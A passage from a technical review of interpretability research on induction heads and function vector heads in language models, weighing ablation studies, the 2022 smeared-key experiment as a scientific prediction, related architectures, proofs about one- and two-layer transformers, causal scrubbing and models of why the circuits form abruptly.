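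Todd and colleagues added the average outputs of the ten highest-scoring heads in GPT-J, out of 448, and called the sum a function vector. Adding this vector to the residual stream about a third of the way through the model raised its accuracy on prompts without examples from 5.5% to 57.5%, averaged over six tasks. They counted only queries that the model answered correctly when it had ten examples. In the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, accuracy rose from 8.2% to 83.8%. The vector for opposites also worked in ordinary sentences. With it, GPT-J completed a sentence beginning 'The word "x", means' with the opposite of the word 55% of the time, up from 1.5%.

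On few-shot prompts, these heads attend mostly to the answers in the examples, as an induction head would. Three of GPT-J's ten heads also have fairly high prefix-matching scores on random tokens, between 0.31 and 0.56. Several of the others attend to the answers in few-shot prompts but show no induction pattern on random tokens.

### Comparing the two kinds of head

Yin and Steinhardt computed both scores for every head in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. Seven of the models are from Pythia, a family of open models with public training checkpoints, four are sizes of GPT-2, and one is the smallest Llama 2. In each model, Yin and Steinhardt classed the top 2% of heads by induction score as induction heads and the top 2% by function vector score as function vector heads.

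In seven of the models, no head was both an induction head and a function vector head, and in the other five the overlap was 5 to 15%. The lack of overlap means little in the smallest model, where each group is 2% of 48 heads, or a single head. It is more convincing in the largest models, where each group has about 20 heads. The prefix-matching and function vector scores are still correlated. In most models, function vector heads rank around the 90th to 95th percentile on prefix matching, and induction heads rank about as high on function vector score.

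They next ablated between 1 and 20% of all heads, replacing each head's output with its average, and measured accuracy on 19 few-shot tasks that were not used to compute the scores. Ablating function vector heads reduced accuracy more than ablating induction heads, and the gap was wider in larger models. But ablating induction heads still reduced accuracy more than ablating random ones, and the effects of the two kinds of ablation became more similar as the number of heads grew.

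The researchers suspected that this was because the two sets of ablated heads increasingly overlapped. They therefore repeated the experiment "with exclusion". When ablating induction heads, they spared any head in the top 2% for function vectors and took the next induction head on the list, and they spared the top 2% of induction heads when ablating function vector heads. They measured the token-loss difference in the same way, on 10,000 texts:

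| Heads ablated, with exclusion | Few-shot accuracy (models above 1 billion parameters) | Token-loss difference (models from about 345 million parameters) |
|---|---|---|
| Induction heads | Falls about as much as with random heads | Falls more |
| Function vector heads | Falls substantially | Falls less |

*How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* reports the same division between the measures in three more models, two of which have unusual layer arrangements.

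In the 70-million-parameter model, ablating induction heads and ablating function vector heads hurt few-shot accuracy about equally. In larger models, ablating function vector heads hurts more, and the gap widens with size. The reason is unclear, since function vector scores show no clear trend with size. They are highest in the Pythia models with 1 and 1.4 billion parameters and low in Llama 2. Ablating induction heads has the larger effect on the token-loss difference, but this gap shrinks as models grow.

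Yin and Steinhardt think their conclusion differs from earlier ones mainly because they used a different measure. In 2022, Olsson and colleagues explicitly chose the loss as their measure, and by that measure the new results favor induction heads. But Olsson and colleagues also said that the loss correlates on average with performance on specific tasks, so it was natural to read their claim more broadly. Yin and Steinhardt's ablations show that loss and task performance can depend on different heads.

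The results do not confirm the 2022 thesis for large models either. Induction heads affect the token-loss difference more than function vector heads do, but this does not show that they account for most of it. If their advantage keeps shrinking beyond 7 billion parameters, extrapolating from small models becomes harder to justify, even on the measure Olsson's team chose.

### Whether exclusion biases the comparison

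The exclusion rule is less even-handed than it looks because the two scores measure different things. A function vector score measures a head's causal effect on few-shot answers, whereas a prefix-matching score measures its attention on random tokens. Sparing the top function vector heads therefore protects the heads already known to matter most for few-shot answers, while sparing the top induction heads protects heads chosen for how they attend to random tokens.

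Suppose a head improves few-shot answers because it does induction. It would score high on both tests, so the rule would exclude it whenever the researchers ablated induction heads. Ablating the remaining induction heads might then do little harm, even though the excluded head was using induction to improve answers. Using different tasks to score the heads and to test the ablations does not remove this problem.

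There are two reasons to think the bias is limited. First, function vector heads mattered more even without exclusion, so the ranking does not depend on the rule. Second, in the seven models with no overlap, exclusion makes no difference until the researchers ablate more than 2% of the heads. In a model with 1,024 heads, the top 2% is about 20 heads, while a function vector head at the 90th to 95th percentile for prefix matching ranks roughly 50th to 100th. Heads ranked that low are not strong induction heads. In Llama-3-8B, for example, Crosbie and Shutova found that only about 3% of heads had a prefix-matching score of 0.3 or more, the cut-off that Fittschen and colleagues use, so these heads would not count as induction heads. The extra damage without exclusion therefore probably came mostly from function vector heads that do only a little induction.

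The bias matters more for the stronger claim that induction heads contribute no more than random heads, because that claim rests on the experiment with exclusion. Some of the heads spared in that experiment may have performed both functions.

The overlap between the scores also does not fully explain the earlier results. Yin and Steinhardt suggest that previous studies credited induction heads with effects that came from their function vector behavior. But Crosbie and Shutova cut accuracy on repeated letters by more than 30 points by ablating about ten heads, and when so few heads are selected, the overlap is zero or small in most of Yin and Steinhardt's models. Llama-3-8B was not one of those models, so it could be an exception. The difference in tasks seems a more likely explanation. Yin and Steinhardt class 32 of their 45 tasks as abstractive, while in Crosbie and Shutova's tasks the model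 could always copy the label. Averaging over mostly abstractive tasks could hide a contribution from induction heads to extractive tasks.

### Two routes for copying

A fairer comparison would choose induction heads by their causal effect too, and report copying tasks separately. Sheridan Feucht, Eric Todd and colleagues at Northeastern University did something close to this in *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* while identifying token-level and concept-level induction heads.

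They gave a model a string of random tokens, a word of several tokens, and then the same random string again, so that the word should come next. The word might be "waxwing", split into "w", "ax" and "wing". To score a head, they took its output at the end of the repeated string and inserted it into a second prompt, in which the string and the word had not appeared earlier. They then gave the model "w" and measured how much more likely the inserted output made "ax". If "ax" became more likely, the head had probably carried information about the whole word, because its output was inserted before the word began. They called such heads concept-level. For token-level heads, they used random tokens in place of the word and measured the probability of the very next token.

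Feucht and colleagues found evidence that token-level and concept-level heads do different work. They gave the models a list of ten words and had them complete a second list with the same words, their translations, their synonyms or their opposites. In Llama 2 7B, ablating the token-level heads damaged only the copying of nonsense, while ablating the concept-level heads damaged only translation, synonyms and opposites. The model could still copy lists of ordinary English words after either ablation, since it could do so with either kind of head.

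The name "dual route" comes from research on reading. Some people with brain injuries can access a word's meaning but not its letters, and one such patient read "canary" as "parrot". The models behaved comparably without their token-level heads. With 32 of them removed, Llama 2 7B changed "my comments to his lines" to "my comments on his lines" and rearranged the rest of the sentence. The intact model repeated the sentence exactly. Llama-3-8B rewrote a short Python loop as a single line that does the same thing.

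Concept-level heads and function vector heads both contribute to translation. Moving the outputs of concept-level heads from a Spanish–Italian prompt into a Japanese–Chinese one made the model give the Spanish word's meaning in Chinese. Moving the outputs of function vector heads from a French–English prompt into a German–Russian one made the model translate the original German word into English instead of Russian, though this did not work for every pair of languages. It seems that the concept-level heads carry the word's meaning and the function vector heads carry the instruction for what to do with it. Ablating either group damages translation, so there may be no good answer to which one "drives" the task.

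These experiments need no exclusion rule, and for Llama 2 they support Yin and Steinhardt on abstractive tasks while showing that copying depends on token-level induction. The results are less clear for Pythia 6.9B, where ablating token-level heads also damaged performance on translation, synonyms and opposites. Feucht's team have no good explanation, but suggest that the two routes may be partly fused because Pythia trained on only 0.3 trillion tokens, against at least 2 trillion for the other models. This complicates the wider comparison, since seven of the 12 models Yin and Steinhardt studied are Pythia models. Yin and Steinhardt found that ablating induction heads in Pythia 6.9B did little more harm than ablating random heads, although they used different tasks and a different score.

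### Induction heads as precursors

The Pythia checkpoints also show when each kind of head forms. Yin and Steinhardt examined eight checkpoints in each of the seven models. Induction heads appear near step 1,000 of 143,000, after about 2 billion tokens, within the window the 2022 paper gives for small models. Function vector heads appear near step 16,000, after about 34 billion tokens. Prefix-matching scores rise sharply and then level off or decline slightly, while function vector scores keep rising gradually until the end of training.

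Some induction heads become function vector heads during training. Many function vector heads earlier had high prefix-matching scores, comparable to those of dedicated induction heads, and these scores fell as their function vector scores rose. The researchers found no change in the opposite direction.

The first of the paper's two conjectures is that induction heads are an early version of function vector heads. On this view, a model learns induction first because it is simple, and some heads later switch to a mechanism that works better on few-shot tasks. This fits the findings that induction heads appear first, that some become function vector heads but not the reverse, and that function vector heads tend to sit in slightly deeper layers. It does not explain why some function vector heads never had high prefix-matching scores.

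The other conjecture is that function vector heads combine induction with some other mechanism. The heads that appear to change would then be performing several functions at once, and their prefix-matching scores would fall because their attention had become more varied. This would explain why the two scores are correlated. But if function vector heads depended on induction, those with low prefix-matching scores should matter less. Ablating them still substantially reduces few-shot accuracy.

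A falling prefix-matching score does not prove that a head's behavior on few-shot tasks has changed, because the test uses only random tokens. A head might get worse at matching arbitrary tokens while still attending to the answers in few-shot prompts. Feucht and colleagues saw a similar development in OLMo 2 7B, where some of the strongest concept-level heads had high token-level scores earlier in training, but the pattern was less clear in Pythia 6.9B.

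Few-shot accuracy begins to rise at about the time that induction heads appear, long before function vector heads do. Induction may therefore account for the early gains even if it contributes little to the finished model's few-shot accuracy. Testing whether function vector heads *need* induction heads to form first requires changing the training process, as *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* later did.

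### What counts as an induction head

Part of the disagreement comes from the "fuzzy" version of the 2022 thesis, which a defender could say concept-level heads confirm. Most of these heads, however, probably would not pass the paper's strict test on random tokens. In the four models that Feucht's team studied, concept-level and token-level scores were either unrelated or negatively correlated, although a few heads worked at both levels.

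One could even describe function vector heads as a kind of induction head. In "hot → cold, big → small, tall →", both kinds attend from the last arrow to "cold" and "small". An induction head then promotes those two words, while a function vector head writes output that leads later layers to produce an opposite. In the terms of Elhage and colleagues, their query-key circuits would be similar on this prompt, but their output-value circuits would differ.

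*Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) describes a mechanism of this sort for "off-by-one addition", in which every sum in the examples is one too high. Its heads are arranged much like an induction circuit, but they carry over the operation "add one" instead of a token, and each head supplies a different part of that operation. Feucht and colleagues also note that another group calls function vector heads "symbolic induction heads".

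Researchers identify function vector heads by their effect on few-shot answers, so it is partly true by definition that these heads drive few-shot accuracy. The more informative finding is that there are so few of them and that most are not strong induction heads. *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations* (2026) selected heads in three Pythia models by their sensitivity to the labels in the examples, and found that some of them work against the correct answer. Yin and Steinhardt's score would not rank the heads that work against it highly, because the score rewards only increases in the correct answer's probability.

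The claim that induction heads drive few-shot learning could still hold under a broad enough definition of "induction head", but it would no longer be tied to the phase change. The 2022 argument depends on heads that pass a simple test and form in the same short window as the jump in the token-loss difference. In Pythia, the heads that matter most for few-shot accuracy in the finished models emerge about 15,000 steps later and strengthen gradually.

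## The claim that this was a predictive success

The 2022 work can matter as an example of method even if its thesis about in-context learning needs revision. Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that a science of AI must explain how training produces a model's behavior, and that too many researchers only describe finished models and fix their faults. They call induction heads "one success story" for the study of training.

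Biderman and colleagues acknowledge that the picture has become more complicated. They cite a finding that in-context learning can be limited to an early stage of training, and they cite Yin and Steinhardt for the idea that models rely less on induction heads as they memorize each task in their weights. This is a loose summary, since the function vector heads that Yin and Steinhardt emphasize still take the task from the examples in the input. Biderman and colleagues conclude that researchers can trust a link between a mechanism and a behavior once it holds up throughout training and in different settings. But by their own standards prediction comes first, and confirming a link is different from predicting something.

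### Kuhn's criteria and three grades of understanding

The standards come from the philosopher Thomas Kuhn, who listed five marks of a good scientific theory in 1977. Biderman and colleagues split one of them to make six. A good theory makes correct predictions, does not contradict itself, fits with other accepted theories, applies beyond the cases it was designed for, needs few independent assumptions, and leads researchers to new phenomena. Biderman and colleagues think most AI research cannot be a candidate because it does not produce theories of this kind.

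To measure progress toward such theories, they propose three abilities, each harder than the one before:

- **Predict:** forecast a property of a model from its training setup, before the run ends and ideally before it begins.
- **Intervene:** notice during training that a model is heading somewhere undesirable, and redirect it.
- **Design:** choose the properties in advance and construct a training procedure that reliably produces them.

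They treat these abilities as signs of understanding but warn against mistaking them for understanding itself. A curve fitted to past training runs may forecast the next run even if nobody knows what drives the trend, and a search through enough configurations may find a recipe that works for unknown reasons.

### Why a prediction counts for more

Philosophers distinguish predicting a fact from accommodating one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018) explains that, in the early sense of the words, a theory predicts a fact that nobody had verified when the theory was constructed, and accommodates a fact that somebody had. Biderman and colleagues give an example of prediction from Charles Darwin. In 1862 he examined an orchid from Madagascar with nectar at the end of a spur nearly 30 cm long, and reasoned that some moth must have a tongue long enough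 to reach it. Naturalists found the moth more than four decades later.

Patrick Maher's *Prediction, Accommodation, and the Logic of Discovery* (1988) lists Kuhn among the many thinkers who held that evidence supports a theory more strongly if the theory predicted it. In Maher's own argument, one person watches 99 coin tosses, recites the results, and predicts heads on the next. Another writes down all 100 results beforehand, also with heads last, and gets the first 99 right. Someone who was only guessing would do that with a probability of $1/2^{99}$, so the second person probably has a method that works. The first person has given no evidence of a method, so the second person's prediction for toss 100 is much easier to believe.

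Karl Popper added that a prediction should be risky, meaning that someone who didn't know the theory would expect a different result, and the theory could easily fail. If supporters can adjust a theory to fit any result, its predictions aren't risky.

John Stuart Mill, however, thought that successful predictions mainly impress the ignorant, and John Maynard Keynes called their special value "altogether imaginary". Keynes thought that people who propose a theory before seeing the data usually have some other reason to believe it, and that this reason is what makes the theory more credible.

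Other philosophers have looked for a better criterion than dates. John Worrall asks whether a theorist *needed* the fact to construct the theory. Astronomers had long known that planets sometimes appear to move backward, but this still supports Copernicus's theory, because it follows directly from the idea that the earth and the planets orbit the sun. Alan Musgrave asks whether the best rival theory leads to the same expectation. Deborah Mayo asks how severe a test was, meaning how likely the hypothesis was to fail it if the hypothesis was false. These questions are more useful than dates for judging the work on induction heads, because the main issue is which explanations each result could have ruled out.

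### Sorting the 2022 findings

| Finding | When researchers knew it | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Induction heads form during the loss bump | Before the thesis | Accommodated |
| One-layer models have no phase change | Before the altered-architecture experiment | Accommodated |
| One-layer models do not fit the scaling laws of deeper ones | Before the thesis | Explained afterward |
| One-layer models with smeared keys improve their token-loss difference | After the experiment | Predicted |
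| Two-layer models with smeared keys improve earlier | After the experiment | Predicted, with a "perhaps" |

The central finding began as an observation. According to the contribution notes of Olsson and colleagues, Chris Olah noticed the bump in a two-layer model and thought to check which parts of the loss changed most across it, which led him to connect it to in-context learning. The thesis grew out of this coincidence in timing, so the coincidence is not an independent test of it. The same coincidence in models of other sizes is better evidence, because it might not have appeared there.

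The circuit needs two layers, so the failure of one-layer models follows directly from it and should count as some evidence by Worrall's standard. Olsson and colleagues nevertheless call it "pretty weak evidence", since one-layer models could differ from deeper ones in many ways. It is especially weak by Musgrave's standard, because the rival idea, that a model learns to combine layers in general during the phase change, predicts the same failure.

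The suggestion that one-layer models depart from the scaling laws because they lack induction heads has the same weakness. Nobody predicted that departure, and any other ability that requires a second layer could explain it equally well. Still, it helps that one mechanism explains several known facts without a new assumption for each.

### The smeared-key experiment

Olsson and colleagues wanted to change when and where induction heads can form, and see whether the token-loss difference changed with them. In a standard transformer, an induction head needs a second layer only because its keys have to contain information about the preceding token. The researchers supplied this information directly. They gave each head $h$ a trainable number $\alpha^h$ and replaced the key at position $j$ with a mixture of that key and the one before it:

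$$k_j^h \leftarrow \sigma(\alpha^h)\, k_j^h + \bigl(1-\sigma(\alpha^h)\bigr)\, k_{j-1}^h$$

The function $\sigma$ keeps the mixing weight between 0 and 1. At 1 the head is ordinary, and at 0 each position uses only the previous token's key. Queries and values are unchanged, so a head that attends to a position still copies the token at that position.

Suppose that "Mrs Dursley" appears in the middle of a text and "Mrs" has just appeared again. In an invented head, a query from "Mrs" scores 10 against a pure "Mrs" key and 0 against any other key. With ten other tokens in the text, the mixing weight has the following effect:

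| Mixing weight $\sigma(\alpha^h)$ | Score at earlier "Mrs" | Score at "Dursley" | Score at current "Mrs" | Attention to "Dursley" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 0 | 10 | about 0% |
| 0.5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 33% |
| 0.1 | 1 | 9 | 1 | 99.8% |

With a weight of 0.1, a single head performs the function of the whole induction circuit. The architecture doesn't guarantee this setting, so it has to be learned in training.

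If induction heads are the main cause of the improvement in in-context learning, one-layer models with smeared keys should go through the phase change, and deeper models might go through it earlier because they no longer have to form a previous-token head. If induction heads are one of several major causes, Olsson and colleagues would expect part of the improvement to come early and the rest at the usual time. If the improvement instead comes from models learning to combine layers in general, smearing the keys of a one-layer model should not produce a phase change, because there are no layers to combine.

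The token-loss difference did improve in one-layer models, where it had not before, and it improved earlier in two-layer models.

The one-layer prediction was risky. No one-layer model had shown the phase change, and the new model differed from the old one by only 12 trainable numbers, one for each attention head. Without the theory, there was little reason to expect so small a change to produce an effect that had otherwise required an extra layer. The result also distinguishes the thesis from its rival in small models, since it shows that the phase change does not require combining layers. The two-layer prediction was less risky. Olsson and colleagues wrote only that the phase change "perhaps might" come earlier, so finding no shift in timing would not have refuted the prediction.

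The paper presents the prediction and the result together, and no separate record shows which came first. This would matter a lot on the simplest view of prediction, which requires the prediction to precede the result. *State of the field*, a review of the philosophical debate, describes a scientist who passes off accommodated results as predictions, and suggests that this seems dishonest because people take predictions to offer more support. The order matters less here if Worrall is right that the question is whether a result was needed to construct the theory. Elhage and colleagues had already worked out the circuit from the weights of ordinary models, without needing the smeared-key result.

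The inference from this result to the thesis has two gaps. First, smeared keys let a head use the preceding token for purposes other than induction. For example, a head could learn to attend to any word that follows a title such as "Mrs" or "Dr", whether or not the title has just appeared again, and some of the improvement might come from such heads. Second, smearing could shift several causes of the improvement at once. If other useful heads also depend on information about the preceding token, smearing would make all of them easier to form, and none of the improvement would still occur at the usual time.

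The experiment provides little evidence about large models. The paper mentions "two-layer and larger models" when reporting the results, but its model descriptions list smeared keys only for one- and two-layer models, with one training run each. A similar result in a 40-layer model would be harder to interpret, because a deep model can form previous-token heads easily and has many other ways of using context. Olsson and colleagues concluded that induction heads are the "minimal mechanism" for a large gain in in-context learning. A minimal mechanism is enough to produce the gain in a small model, but a large model may get much of its gain in other ways, and the few-shot results suggest that it does. The experiment also gives no number for when the phase change should happen, though later researchers tried to supply one.

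### From prediction to design

By the standards of Biderman and colleagues, the smeared-key experiment is a modest case of predicting a property from the training setup. It was not an intervention in their sense, because the researchers changed the architecture before training rather than redirecting a run in progress. It also came close to design, and two years later a group at the Chinese company Baichuan proposed using the same idea to improve language models.

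Xu, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *KV Shifting Attention Enhances Language Modeling*, mix each position's key with the previous one, as in the smeared-key models, and do the same to its value:

$$\hat{k}_j = \alpha_1 k_j + \alpha_2 k_{j-1}, \qquad \hat{v}_j = \beta_1 v_j + \beta_2 v_{j-1}$$

Each pair of keys and values has its own four trainable numbers. With $\alpha_1 = 0$, $\alpha_2 = 1$, $\beta_1 = 1$ and $\beta_2 = 0$, a head matches the previous token and copies the current one, which is induction. Xu and colleagues proved that one such head in a single layer can perform an idealized version of the task exactly.

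They then trained models of about 20 million parameters on random sequences in which each token always had the same successor. A standard one-layer model had difficulty learning the task. A standard two-layer model learned it perfectly, and a one-layer model with the shifted keys and values did so with much less training. A standard four-layer model learned no faster than the two-layer one. The shifted keys and values made no difference on another task, which required memorizing fixed three-word sequences. The advantage therefore seems specific to using the context, as one would expect from the theory.

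The new design improved larger models too. With 2.9 billion parameters and 500 billion training tokens, it averaged 38.6% on a set of benchmarks, compared with 36.5% for the standard design. With 19 billion parameters and 200 billion tokens, the averages were 38.8% and 38.1%. These were single runs on private data, but the new design had a lower training loss in all five pairs of runs at 1.5 billion parameters.

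Xu and colleagues regard this as implicit evidence that learning induction heads is important for language modeling. Their trained 2.9-billion-parameter model offers some support. In 17 of its 128 key-value pairs, the previous token dominates the key and the current token dominates the value, as induction requires. In another 102, the key and value come mainly from the same token. Letting the keys and values reach two or three tokens back instead of one did not help. This also fits their view, since induction requires a shift of only one token.

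However, Allen-Zhu (2025), in *Physics of Language Models*, gets similar benefits from a less specific change. His Canon layers add a learned weighted sum of the current position and the three before it, at up to four points in every layer. An 8-billion-parameter model with Canon layers and a reduced role for position encoding needed about 30% fewer training tokens to match the standard model's best score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. He attributes the benefits to attention being a wasteful way to fetch information from a few tokens back. In his earlier experiments, even fixed random mixing weights gave large gains, which are hard to attribute to a carefully arranged induction head.

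Mixing neighboring tokens could help for both reasons, and Xu's benchmark scores can't separate their effects. Ablating the induction heads in both kinds of model and checking how much of the advantage remained could do so. Meanwhile, the practice has spread. Allen-Zhu notes that two very large open models, Inkling and Marin, now apply short mixing operations to their keys. This may be an example of what Biderman and colleagues warn about, where a design works before anyone knows which explanation is correct.

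### Proofs about one layer and two

The argument that a single layer cannot form the standard circuit leaves open whether it could complete repeated patterns in some other way. Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024), in *One-layer transformers fail to solve the induction heads task*, proved that no method will do unless the model is very large. Their task is to output, at every position, the token that followed the most recent earlier occurrence of the current token. If a one-layer transformer with $h$ heads, vectors of $m$ numbers and $p$ bits of precision solves this for every sequence of length $n$, then

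$$h \cdot m \cdot p = \Omega(n),$$

which means that the product on the left must grow at least in proportion to the length of the sequence.

The proof turns the transformer into a way of sending a message. Alice has a list of $k$ bits, and Bob has a number that picks out one of them. Alice may send Bob one message, after which he has to name the bit. As she does not know which bit he wants, she must send at least $k$ bits in total. The proof then goes as follows:

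1. Alice and Bob together form a sequence in which each of her bits follows a token chosen by Bob. He chooses "?" before the bit he wants and "0" before all the others, and the sequence ends with another "?". If her bits are 1, 0, 1, 1 and he wants the third, the sequence is 0 **1** 0 **0** ? **1** 0 **1** ?, with her bits in bold.
2. A transformer that solves the task has to output the bit that followed the earlier "?", which is the one Bob wants.
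3. In a single layer, each head's output at the end is a weighted average over the positions, and each position's contribution depends only on its own token and place. Alice can therefore add up the contributions of her tokens without knowing Bob's.
4. She sends him these totals, which take roughly $m \cdot p$ bits per head, or $h \cdot m \cdot p$ bits for all heads, up to a constant factor. Bob adds his own tokens' contributions and reads off the answer.
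5. Since the message must contain at least $k$ bits, and $k$ is about half of $n$, the product $h \cdot m \cdot p$ has to grow with $n$.

This strategy does not work with a second layer. After the first layer, the position of Alice's third bit can also encode that "?" came before it, so her contributions are no longer independent of Bob's tokens. Two layers can solve the task with a fixed number of heads, fixed-size vectors, and precision that grows only with the logarithm of $n$.

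The theorem describes how the required size grows but does not show that the one-layer models of 2022 were too small. Those models had 12 heads, a residual stream of 768 numbers and a context of 8,192 tokens. At an assumed precision of 16 bits, $h \cdot m \cdot p$ is about 147,000, far more than the number of tokens, so their failure may have more to do with the difficulty of training than with what one layer can represent. Sanford and colleagues cite an earlier study in which one-layer models were hard to train on the task, and Xu's one-layer model was also hard to train.

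Two layers can do more than ordinary induction. *How Transformers Get Rich* (2024) proves that ordinary induction needs only one head in each layer and no MLP. The first head can attend by position alone and the second by token content alone, like the previous-token head and induction head in the standard circuit. In *What One Cannot, Two Can* (2025), Ekbote and colleagues prove that two layers with one head each can also match on the last $k$ tokens, for any $k$, if the model has MLPs and normalizes its vectors. The best earlier construction with one head per layer needed three layers.

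An easier version of their construction, with two heads in the first layer, shows how one vector can record both the tokens and their order. One head summarizes the last $k$ tokens, including the current one, and gives each token three times the weight of the one after it. For "red fox", the summary is ¼ fox + ¾ red. The other head summarizes the $k$ tokens before the current one in the same way, so the position just after an earlier "red fox" also holds ¼ fox + ¾ red. The second layer compares the current position's first summary with every position's second summary by cosine similarity, which measures how closely two vectors point in the same direction. An earlier "red fox" scores 1, "fox red" scores 0.6, and "blue fox" scores 0.1. If the second-layer head sharply favors the highest score, it attends only to complete matches.

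These are proofs that suitable weights exist. Ekbote and colleagues prove that training finds an induction head, but their proof covers only a simplified model that matches on a single token. Researchers at Redwood Research tested the circuit itself and found that real two-layer models do learn some longer matches.

### How much of the circuit is right

A theory can correctly predict an experiment's result and still leave out much of the mechanism. Redwood Research's replication, published with the 2022 paper, replaced only the heads' attention patterns and still left about a quarter of the induction head's effect on the loss unexplained. Redwood's *Causal Scrubbing* later introduced a stricter test. The researchers state which information a computation is supposed to depend on and replace everything else with values from unrelated text. If their account is correct, the model should perform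 as well as before.

The post *causal scrubbing results on induction heads* applies this to a two-layer attention-only model with eight heads per layer. The researchers measured the loss only after tokens for which induction tends to be especially helpful. The intact model had a loss of 0.160 there, and feeding unrelated text to its two induction heads raised this to 0.213. They then asked how much of the difference of 0.053 each part of the standard description could recover:

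| Claim about the induction heads | Loss difference recovered |
|---|---|
| Values come only from the token at the attended position | 90% |
| Keys come only from the previous-token head | 79% |
| Queries come only from the current token | 51% |
| All three together | 35% |

The claim about queries held up least well. In this model, the induction heads' queries also draw on first-layer heads that attend mainly to copies of the current token and pass on an altered version of it. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues found a similar contribution in their own two-layer model.

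The researchers revised the description step by step. Including the average effect of all first-layer heads raised the combined figure to 62%, and letting queries and keys depend on the last three tokens raised it to 76%. Treating three of the first-layer heads as if they always attended to the current token raised it to 86%. Finally, adding simple rules for when the previous-token head behaves unusually, such as after "a" or "an", where it tends to look two tokens back, raised it to 89%. All these figures would be lower on ordinary tokens.

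The 35% result comes closest to testing a prediction, because the standard description existed before Redwood ran the experiment. When the Redwood researchers asked some of the 2022 paper's authors to guess the result, their answers were roughly right, which suggests that they already regarded the simple circuit as only an outline. The 89% result came from adjusting the description to fit the data, since the researchers used each result to decide what to add next, and they worked with a single model.

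The revised figure still has value when judged by Mayo's question. She gives the example of averaging a class's test scores. The resulting claim about the average fits the data by construction, but it could hardly have fitted them if it were false. Likewise, if the induction heads had needed information from much further back, allowing only the last three tokens could not have recovered so much of the loss. It is less certain whether the added details, such as the rule about "a" and "an", would hold in another model.

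The missing details barely weaken the smeared-key prediction, which required only that an induction head's keys carry information about the preceding token. The claim about keys recovered 79% of the loss difference by itself. The description failed most clearly on the queries, which Olsson and colleagues had left unchanged in their experiment.

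## Why induction heads form abruptly

Induction heads form over a percent or two of a large model's training, even though each training step changes the weights only slightly. Describing the finished circuit does not explain why it forms so suddenly.

Most explanations start from the dependence between the parts of the circuit. A previous-token head records, at each position, which token came just before. An induction head uses this record to find the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current token, and then copies it. None of these steps helps complete a pattern without the others, so training strengthens each one very little until the others have begun to form.

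### How a product of small numbers grows

A toy example shows how this dependence can produce a long wait and then a fast rise. Suppose a model's success depends on the product of three strengths, $a$, $b$ and $c$, and the product should equal 1:

$$L = \tfrac{1}{2}(1 - abc)^2, \qquad \frac{da}{dt} = bc\,(1 - abc)$$

The second equation gives the speed at which gradient descent increases $a$, and $b$ and $c$ follow the same rule. If all three start at 0.1, $bc$ is only 0.01, so $a$ hardly moves. As the factors grow, each one speeds up the other two:

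| Time | Each factor | Product | Loss, as a share of its value at a product of zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 | 0.001 | 99.8% |
| 5.0 | 0.2 | 0.008 | 98.4% |
| 8.1 | 0.5 | 0.125 | 76.6% |
| 9.2 | 0.8 | 0.512 | 23.8% |
| 9.5 | 0.9 | 0.729 | 7.3% |

More than half of the loss disappears between times 8.1 and 9.2, although every quantity changes smoothly. If $b$ and $c$ equal 1 from the start, $a$ grows without delay and there is no plateau. The loss then falls fastest at the beginning, from 81% to 11% within one unit of time. This suggests supplying some parts of the circuit in a real network in advance and testing whether the rest forms smoothly.

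### Supplying parts of the circuit in advance

Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024), in *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, studied how induction heads form in a two-layer attention-only transformer. Each input showed two handwritten characters, each followed by a label, and then repeated one of the characters. The model had to give that character's label. The researchers assigned the labels at random in every sequence, so memorizing them could not help. Accuracy first settled at 50%, because the model had learned to choose one of the two labels in the input but not which one. Accuracy then rose to 99.99% as induction heads formed.

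The researchers then "clamped" parts of the computation, which means that they fixed them at their ideal values throughout training while the model learned the rest. They used a model with a single induction head:

| Supplied from the start | How the model learned the rest |
|---|---|
| Nothing | Plateau, then a drop in loss lasting about 200,000 steps |
| Perfect previous-token attention | Similar plateau and drop |
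| The whole previous-token head | Plateau, then a drop lasting about 75,000 steps |
| Copying | Short plateau, then a drop lasting about 50,000 steps |
| The previous-token head and copying | Nearly smooth improvement |
| Everything except copying | Smooth improvement |

Singh and colleagues concluded that induction heads form abruptly because three subcircuits interact. One marks each position with the previous token, another matches the query to those marks, and the third copies the label to the output. Researchers had often suspected that the first two contributed to the abruptness, but assumed that copying was easy to learn.

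Training on more kinds of character made the model slower to learn matching but not copying, while training on more labels made it slower to learn copying but not matching. Both changes delayed the jump, which further supports the idea that it happens only once the slowest part of the circuit has been learned.

Clamping may exaggerate how much the parts delay one another's learning. When Singh and colleagues supplied the previous-token head, they also kept its output separate from the other information in the residual stream, a separation the model normally has to learn. Some of the faster learning may come from this separation.

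The full model also formed several induction heads, although one was enough for the task. Removing the strongest head lowered accuracy by only a percentage point or two, because the weaker heads together could compensate. But models restricted to one induction head took longer to learn the task. Extra heads can therefore speed up learning even if removing any one of them after training has little effect.

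### The order in which the parts form

The factors in the toy example grow together, but two other studies found that the parts of the circuit form in a particular order. Reddy (2024), in *The Mechanistic Basis of Data Dependence and Abrupt Learning*, trained a network with two single-head attention layers followed by a small classifier. Each input contained eight labeled items and then a target item to label, with 32 possible labels overall. Accuracy first rose slowly from about 1/32 toward 1/8 as the network learned to guess among the labels in the input. It then jumped, just as the first head began attending to the previous token and the second to the correct label.

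Reddy replaced the two attention layers with just two trainable numbers, one for the strength of previous-token attention and one for the strength of matching. The jump remained. He then simplified the model further, to three numbers that all start at zero: $\beta_1$ for previous-token attention, $\alpha$ for matching and $\xi$ for the classifier's ability to turn a retrieved label into the right output. With $N$ labeled items in the input,

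$$y = \alpha\,\frac{e^{\beta_1}}{e^{\beta_1} + N}, \qquad z = \xi\,\frac{e^{y} - 1}{e^{y} + 2N}$$

The fraction in the first equation is the attention that a label pays to the item before it. The value $y$ is the score that the target gives the correct label, and $z$ is that label's lead over the other labels in the input. The equations lead to the following sequence:

1. At the start, $y$ and $z$ are zero, so changing $\alpha$ or $\beta_1$ alone does nothing. Only $\xi$ gets a push, because even evenly spread attention helps the classifier favor the eight labels in the input over the 24 that are absent.
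2. Once $\xi$ is above zero, better matching lowers the loss. Untrained previous-token attention is weak, but a label still pays 1/9 of its attention to the right item, which gives $\alpha$ something to work with.
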